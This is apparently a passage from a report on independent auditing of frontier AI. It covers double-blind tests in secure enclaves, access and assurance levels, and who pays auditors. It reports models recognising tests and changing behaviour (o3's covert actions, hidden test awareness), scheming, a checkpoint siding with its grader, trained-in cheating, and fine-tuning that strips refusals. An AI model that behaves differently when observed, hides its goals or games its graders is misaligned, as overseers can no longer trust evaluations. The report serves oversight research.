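1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, while the evaluator prepares the questions and the test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party one special power, to switch the enclave off.
3. Both check the attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to develop against.
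5. Both upload their real material and their code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose, or to both.

AVERI took its questions from AILuminate's reserve set, and they covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. No model had processed them before. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute used private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither organisation's questions nor the model's responses.

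### Where the Gemini test fell short of the design

Gemini's code relied on Google's own versions of some basic functions. Replacing them with open-source ones was too large a job for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The list was meant to stop hidden code from leaking the questions, so for the unchecked code AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other barriers.

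Some of those barriers also depended on Google. An enclave protects its users from the cloud company, which here was also the company being tested. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. But nobody else can reproduce an individual build, because the process uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but the method is meant to make such trust unnecessary, and in this test it did so only partly.

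The participants wrote the technical report themselves, and half of its 30 authors list a Google affiliation. Trask, the first author, lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. These ties make the report's list of weaknesses more credible than its claims of success, which outsiders are less able to check.

The test was also small. Flash-Lite was more than a year old, having first appeared in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*. It ran on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing, whereas the largest models need many.

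An experiment by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, suggests that enclaves can handle much larger models. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave's protections slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. Their company, Tinfoil, provided the platform, so they have an interest in a low figure. The slowdown rose to 33.4% when Pour Demain also recorded the model's internal activity. Normally the software replays a stored sequence of instructions for each piece of text the model produces. The recording tool turned this shortcut off, so the computer had to send hundreds of separate instructions to the graphics processors across an encrypted link.

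GLM-5.1 still fitted on one group of eight processors and its weights were already public, so nobody had to protect a secret model spread over a large cluster. OpenMined had earlier warned that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could reveal information about a model.

That warning came from a 2024 trial described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. OpenMined ran the trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). It tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. Neither side risked anything confidential. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call, of which the computer spent only 1 minute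 and 11 seconds moving files, running the test and returning the results.

The 2026 test used a real commercial model and real secret questions. It also addressed a gap in the earlier design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could read the institute's test code in that design. The 2024 trial was stronger in one respect, because Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA verified the attestation and neither owned the model.

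Both cases took people's time more than any other resource. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. This work should take less time if evaluators can reuse contracts and approved code, and medical testing may give them some practice at that. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a similar service that lets hospitals test medical AI without revealing patient records to the developer (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

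### Proving a score without trusting a chip

Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and by deliberately causing faults in the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on the chip. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

For an AI model, the statement to be proved would be "a model with these fixed weights gave these answers to these questions". The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that weights matching the code give the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof, and a developer that used different weights or made up the answers could not, in practice, produce a valid one.

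*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of inference for a model at the scale of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole evaluations, so that a developer can prove that a model with private weights reached a stated score. This method protects readers from an invented score, but its questions are public, so a developer can still train on them.

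These proofs are also expensive, because the developer must turn every step of the model's calculation into equations. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as orders of magnitude slower than its own, which uses enclaves. Running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics processor cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Enclaves on graphics processors, such as those Google and Pour Demain used, avoid most of this extra cost. Of the two methods, only enclaves look practical for large models today, so evaluators will have to place some trust in chip makers.

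### The right model, good questions and a published result

Even a flawless double-blind test shows only that the questions stayed secret and that the agreed code ran on the weights the developer supplied. Calder could supply a more cautious version of Orrin than the one it sells. None of the seven steps compares the weights in the enclave with those behind the public service.

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to make that comparison. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer runs its public service in enclaves too. Before answering a user, the service checks that its model's hash matches the one in the record, and each answer comes with a signed confirmation. Calder could no longer swap models unnoticed, but it would have to move its whole service into enclaves.

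The design also lets a developer test a compressed copy of a model and sell the full version, with proof that the copy came from the full version but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

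Secrecy can make it harder to tell whether the questions are good. Developers have a strong incentive to look for errors that lower their scores, but in a double-blind test they cannot see the questions or the grading. If AVERI had misjudged an answer, Google could not have pointed it out. Google also could not reproduce a dangerous answer to fix its cause unless AVERI revealed enough to make that question useless for later tests. A separate reviewer, bound to secrecy, could check a sample of questions and grades for errors.

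Developers can also influence a test without seeing its questions, by helping to decide which dangers it covers. An MLCommons working group defined AILuminate's danger categories and what counts as a violation. The group's members include Amazon and Anthropic as well as AVERI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Outside suppliers wrote the questions under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the questions broadly with the group. This keeps companies from training on them.

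An enclave sends results only to recipients the parties have chosen. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Neither organisation published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. Developers can also refuse a test, since the enclave runs nothing without their approval. Beers and Toner propose laws that would require developers to accept important research they would rather decline.

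The same technology could make results harder to suppress. In the system by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave sends each score directly to a public log. A developer that agreed to this before the test could not withdraw a bad result afterwards. If the log also recorded every run, readers could see how many attempts came before a published score.

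## How much must an auditor see before its conclusion can be relied on?

Keeping test questions secret makes the results more trustworthy, but many of a developer's safety claims are not about test results. An auditor can learn whether Orrin can write a convincing scam email just by asking it for one, but to learn whether Calder kept a safeguard running for three months, the auditor needs the company's records and some reason to believe that nobody has altered them.

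### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full argument that auditors must do more than question a model. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only write inputs and read outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computing power.

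A model can receive a practically endless variety of inputs, so an auditor who only asks questions can find faults but can't prove there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. The auditor can look for examples of pandering by asking questions. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program's predictions are no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a list of harmless answers, though the program may be too crude to find a signal that is there.

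Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, can reveal abilities that an auditor would miss by only asking it questions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models often retain the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all of the refusals. An auditor who can fine-tune Orrin can therefore learn what someone who stole a copy could do with it.

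The later reply *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access works on any model whatever its design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not say when an auditor needs deeper access. The two positions are compatible on most points, since Casper and colleagues agree that questioning a model can reveal faults. But the claim that black-box tests show how a model behaves in practice has become harder to defend, because newer models often detect that they are being tested.

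### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to edit the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, notes that this experiment is impossible with black-box access.

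Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research and AVERI want outside evaluators to get the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They also propose that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer's own, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Both organisations evaluate models and would benefit from such a rule, but Anthropic's experiments support their concern. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

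Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was one of those two models. Apollo received an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. It did not attribute the lack of a formal assessment to being refused access.

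The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and did publish findings. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged research in the institute's tests, and it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. The institute listed this awareness among the limits of its results. Apollo's refusal was probably clearer for readers, who could easily have mistaken "no egregious misbehaviour" for a pass.

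### Examining the training run

If a finished model can hide its intentions, an auditor might do better to examine earlier versions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues for this approach to detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection only if it judges well when to act on those goals and investigators can't follow its reasoning. A checkpoint from earlier in training may have worse judgment or reasoning that is easier to follow. Later training might teach the model to conceal the goal without removing it. Apollo is very uncertain whether this happens, but considers it likely enough to justify developing the practice of assessing training runs now.

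It proposes three kinds of assessment, which expose different amounts of the developer's secrets:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test saved versions of the model. The developer can run the tests and return the results, or let the evaluator question each version directly, which allows follow-up questions.
- In data inspections, outsiders examine the example answers, practice tasks and rewards used in training. This can show whether training actually rewarded deception, which an evaluator's own test scenarios cannot.
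- In process reviews, the developer shares a log of the problems its staff noticed and how they responded. Staff who see alarming reasoning might train the model on nicer-looking examples. If they do this often enough, they may teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning.

Apollo has since tried the first kind on checkpoints from an o3 training run. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that in a scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the program that graded it, against its developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Testing several checkpoints can therefore reveal how a tendency develops. But this tendency grew more visible as training went on, so the result does not support Apollo's central worry that a dangerous tendency could appear and then disappear from view.

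The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can miss without access to training. OpenAI reported that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model responsible. Three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Research. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how it arose.

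Training-run assessments could still miss a model that starts scheming only after release. In a comment on Apollo's proposal, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research called this somewhat more plausible than a model becoming deceptive during training. Apollo also plans to conduct these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into the four AI Assurance Levels. Each level shows how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026, which they describe as very uncertain.

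| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can detect | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some documents and interviews, typically over a few weeks | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Feasible now; $300,000–$600,000 |
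| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment; about $1 million or more |
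| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant document or employee, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

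The entries on what each level can detect are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 review an audit.

### One claim at each level

Suppose Calder says, "Our hacking filter was active throughout the 90 days in which staff used Orrin internally." The word "throughout" covers every day and every copy of the model.

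At AAL-1, the auditor could switch the filter on and off and confirm that it blocks hacking requests on the version Calder supplied. The auditor could also obtain a signed statement from Calder that the filter had been on for all 90 days, but could not check it. The auditor should therefore report only that the filter works on the supplied version and that Calder says it was active for the 90 days.

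At AAL-2, the auditor could compare a sample of the filter's logs with incident records and interview the engineers who could turn it off. Suppose the filter was off for 5 of the 90 days and the auditor examines 10 days chosen at random. The chance that all 5 of those days fall among the 80 it does not examine is (80/90) × (79/89) × (78/88) × (77/87) × (76/86), or about 55%. Examining 30 days cuts the chance of missing the problem to about 12%. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore say only that it found no gap on the days it checked, not that the filter was on throughout. The sample would be even weaker evidence if Calder had chosen the days or kept a second copy of Orrin outside the logs.

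At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor the filter every day and compare Orrin's recorded computing use with the company's total. A large unrecorded copy would show up as unexplained computing use. The auditor could then conclude that the filter was active on every known copy and that no hidden use exceeded an agreed limit. The auditor would also need the authority to interview anyone relevant, whereas OpenAI's four outside assessors have to ask before they can speak to staff who are not on an approved list.

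The AAL-3 conclusion would fail if Calder had tampered with the monitoring system. At AAL-4, separate teams would look for such tampering, inspect the machines without warning and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Their findings could support Calder's claim even for a reader who assumes the company would cheat.

An auditor who arrives on day 91 cannot monitor the previous 90 days. If Calder wants AAL-3 assurance for the whole period, it has to admit the auditor before the first day.

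### Conclusions that expire

An auditor's conclusion can be correct when it is signed but become misleading within a week. For example, Calder might relax the filter or connect Orrin to a new tool. Even with the same weights, Orrin could then cause harm that the auditor had no reason to test for.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching validity conditions to each conclusion, specifying the model version, safety settings and type of release it covers, and which changes require a new review. After such a change, the conclusion would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor had examined the change. A conclusion about Orrin might cover only staff use of version 2 with the March filter settings, and be suspended if Calder changed the filter or gave customers access.

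Different things would need checking at different intervals. An auditor might review the company's decision-making once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to watch for daily changes in the model's behaviour. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But developers may update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change aircraft.

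Validity conditions work only if somebody notices when they no longer hold. At AAL-1, that would mostly depend on Calder reporting its own changes. There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to require a review. If the limit is too low, trivial updates will trigger constant reviews, but if it is too high, Calder could make a major change in small steps without one.

### Developers' objections

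The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, supports outside assessment but wants limits on it. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", protecting model weights and training data, and having assessors prove that they can keep information confidential before they receive any confidential material.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model's internals without taking its weights away. The developer could run the auditor's tests on its own servers, or auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Enclaves could also protect the weights. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

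These measures protect some secrets better than others. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit into a few sentences, such as a better training method. A developer can protect bulk information by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but it has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect ideas, because an evaluator can remember them. The secrecy objection is therefore weaker against checkpoint tests than against data inspections, which can require an evaluator to learn how the training method works.

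Developers also object to the resources that outside testing requires. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a full set of evaluations takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few people have both the testing skills and the specialist knowledge. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review the methods and evidence behind some worst-case experiments, instead of running their own tests, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside large AI companies. Such a review can expose bad reasoning, but the Forum acknowledges that it will not catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

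Brundage and colleagues want developers to supply the computing power and technical help that auditors need. Assessments of training runs may be easier to fit in than tests of finished models, since Apollo Research expects them to happen alongside training without delaying a release. They would still take up the developer's staff time.

Under the Forum's approach, developers largely decide how deep an assessment goes, so they also decide what the "minimum" is. Brundage and colleagues would let an independent mediator settle disputes about access. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For instance, if Calder withheld a month of the filter's logs without a good reason, the auditor would count the missing month against the claim that the filter was always on.

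## Does it matter who pays and chooses the auditor?

An auditor that counts missing logs against Calder may not get Calder's business next year. The strongest evidence on how much this pressure matters comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed who chose and paid factories' auditors and then checked the auditors' measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards seemed strong. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

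In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the system still worked badly. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

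The economists and the regulator tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this type of audit, left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
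- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect these checks. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage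 points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of those where it exceeded the limit by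 less than half.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed to the results, because every plant in the new arrangement received all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. A pool that pays a flat fee does not on its own stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. There is some evidence on pay for accuracy, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants in the new arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as this pay began, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is no separate estimate for random assignment, which took the choice of auditor away from the plant.

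### Credit ratings and company accounts

The evidence from finance is weaker because it comes from comparing existing arrangements. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower that issues a bond often pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but not easily one that grows with the business at stake.

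Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds sold to investors. The surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so closeness to the customer seems to matter as well as who pays.

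The best-known case in auditing is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The scandal persuaded American lawmakers to restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, though a single case cannot show how often fees corrupt audits. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not require this.

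Other findings complicate the case against client-paid audits. Gujarat's existing three-year limit on keeping the same auditor did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the plant also chose the next auditor. Changing auditors also means that the new one must learn the client's books. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. In a companion study, the same economists found some evidence that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old rules. Some clients evidently want a report that others will believe. Calder might too, if its customers could tell a rigorous auditor from a lenient one.

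### When honesty pays

A simple model helps explain what random assignment and repeat checks each contribute. Suppose an auditor finds that Orrin fails a safety standard and must decide whether to report the failure or write a false pass. Let:

- *d* be the chance that someone discovers a false report;
- *L* be what the auditor loses if that happens;
- *r* be how much an honest bad report raises the chance that Calder drops the auditor;
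- *V* be the profit the auditor expects from Calder's future business.

An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when *d* × *L* is greater than *r* × *V*.

Suppose the auditor expects five more reviews from Calder at a profit of $100,000 each, so *V* is $500,000, and that a bad report raises the chance of losing them by 60 percentage points. An honest bad report then has an expected cost of $300,000. A false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $2 million in business from other clients. The expected cost of the false pass is therefore $100,000, which makes it more profitable than the honest report.

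If a government agency assigns auditors at random, the report no longer affects who gets the next job, and *r* falls to zero. If the agency instead lets Calder choose the auditor but repeats 20% of audits, and a repeat always exposes a false report, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected penalty for a false pass | More profitable report |
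|---|---|---|---|
| Calder chooses, no repeat checks | $300,000 | $100,000 | False |
| Random assignment, no repeat checks | $0 | $100,000 | Honest |
| Calder chooses, 20% repeat checks | $300,000 | $480,000 | Honest |
| Random assignment, 20% repeat checks | $0 | $480,000 | Honest |

With these numbers, either change is enough to make a false pass unprofitable for the auditor, but Calder could still offer a bribe. Under random assignment alone, any secret payment above $100,000 would make the false pass profitable again. Adding repeat checks raises that price to $480,000, which is still cheap if a delayed launch would cost Calder $10 million. Deterring a bribe of that size would require a much larger penalty or a much higher chance of discovery.

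Under this model, an auditor should also have many clients. If it had only $200,000 of other business to lose, the expected penalty would be $48,000 even with repeat checks, and keeping Calder as a client would again be worth more. Random assignment would also lose its effect if developers could vote on which auditors stay in the pool, because auditors known for strictness would then lose work.

Auditors can be biased without making any such calculation. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and co-authors, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results suggest that changing the terms of auditors' work still helps.

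### How AI evaluators are funded

AI evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators' policies on developers' money vary widely.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and its *Why donate?* explains that it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than the policy its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described, which allowed AI-company employees other than senior decision-makers to provide up to half of METR's funding.

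However, METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses this for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so some of it replaces METR's own spending. If a developer withdrew it, METR's costs would rise. METR discloses the arrangement, but its funding page doesn't list the value of the free use or the amounts of the donations METR receives.

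Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and charges the organisations it works for a market rate, on the view that evaluators deserve fair pay. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), payment may not depend on the outcome, Apollo accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in an organisation may not take part in evaluating it. These rules keep the fee for the current job independent of the outcome and remove some personal conflicts, but they leave the hope of another contract, which is *V* in the model. Apollo presents charging its clients as an interim solution until the field develops better ones.

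AVERI, like METR, takes no cash from frontier developers. Some developers also hire commercial security auditors, which depend on client fees.

Epoch AI accepted funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath, but its largest recent grants come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three of these grants in 2026, totalling about $26.1 million, including $22.7 million in October. Grants of this size make an organisation less dependent on AI developers, but a single large donor can also withdraw its support.

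Small evaluators are especially exposed to pressure from the clients who pay them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21–50 and Apollo's at 15–20. If a team of 20 costs $4 million a year, a single $1 million audit fee would cover a quarter of its costs but would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

Developers also fund evaluations through grants. Anthropic set up a $5 million programme for outsiders to build open-source tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. It promised that grantees would work independently and publish their tests. A company that runs a grant programme still influences which questions outsiders study. Apollo's own rules would bar it from accepting such a grant from a developer it evaluates.

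### Letting developers choose

Some recent proposals would make outside checks compulsory but let developers choose the checker. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations for a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

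Supporters of this model argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, verifiers also compete for developers' approval. A verifier could win customers by being quicker and better informed, or by being less strict. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency only if someone checks the verifiers' work. Gujarat's auditors underreported pollution even though they could lose their certificates.

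### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its annual capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, when that spending was $19–100 billion per company, the contribution would have been roughly $10–50 million each. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels.

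Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that governments should contribute to such a pool as well. She fears that AI audits will repeat the mistakes of the bond market before the 2008 crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

The main objection to a common fund is that the companies that finance it could still influence it. No company could punish an evaluator alone, but together they could reduce their contributions or press for undemanding entry criteria. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money may face antitrust problems. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum represents the developers, so its involvement would make the fund look less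 independent. A compulsory levy would at least stop companies from leaving the fund after a bad report.

### Developers pay, someone else chooses

Developers could keep paying for evaluations while a regulator chooses the evaluator. Anthropic (2026) suggests a version of this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. Agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic wants to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It also supports pooled or government funding, so it does not treat assignment as sufficient.

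Assigning evaluators works only if the regulator also sets the fee. Evaluators that bid on price may run fewer tests, and if Calder can negotiate the fee after the assignment, it can reward a lenient evaluator.

The hardest part is finding evaluators who can replace one another. A lottery between SecureBio and Apollo for a biological test would make no sense, since Apollo studies deception. A regulator could draw lots within each speciality, but some may have only two or three qualified organisations, so Calder would soon know who was likely to examine it next. Developers would also have to let in people they had not vetted, so the regulator would have to check evaluators' security before the draw. Longer assignments would give evaluators time to learn how Calder works, but also to grow close to its staff.

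### Public money

Governments can finance outside evaluators or employ their own. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has substantially less. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

Public funding frees evaluators from having to please a paying customer, but it makes them depend on a government's budget and priorities. Public funding also does not guarantee good checks. Gujarat introduced private audits because public inspections seemed to be failing, and its improved system had independent colleges check the private auditors' work. A government that pays the evaluators must still decide whether Calder may choose among them.

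### Insurers

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risks has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers a promising source of funding for audits, but they don't recommend a particular funding model because the evidence is so limited.

Germany has a precedent for combining inspection with insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices. But Koivula and Tlaie, who describe this history, point out that AI could cause global damage, while insurers usually cover more local risks. They also argue that insurance needs clear liability laws, because an insurer faces little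 risk of having to pay claims if nobody can establish who is liable for the harm.

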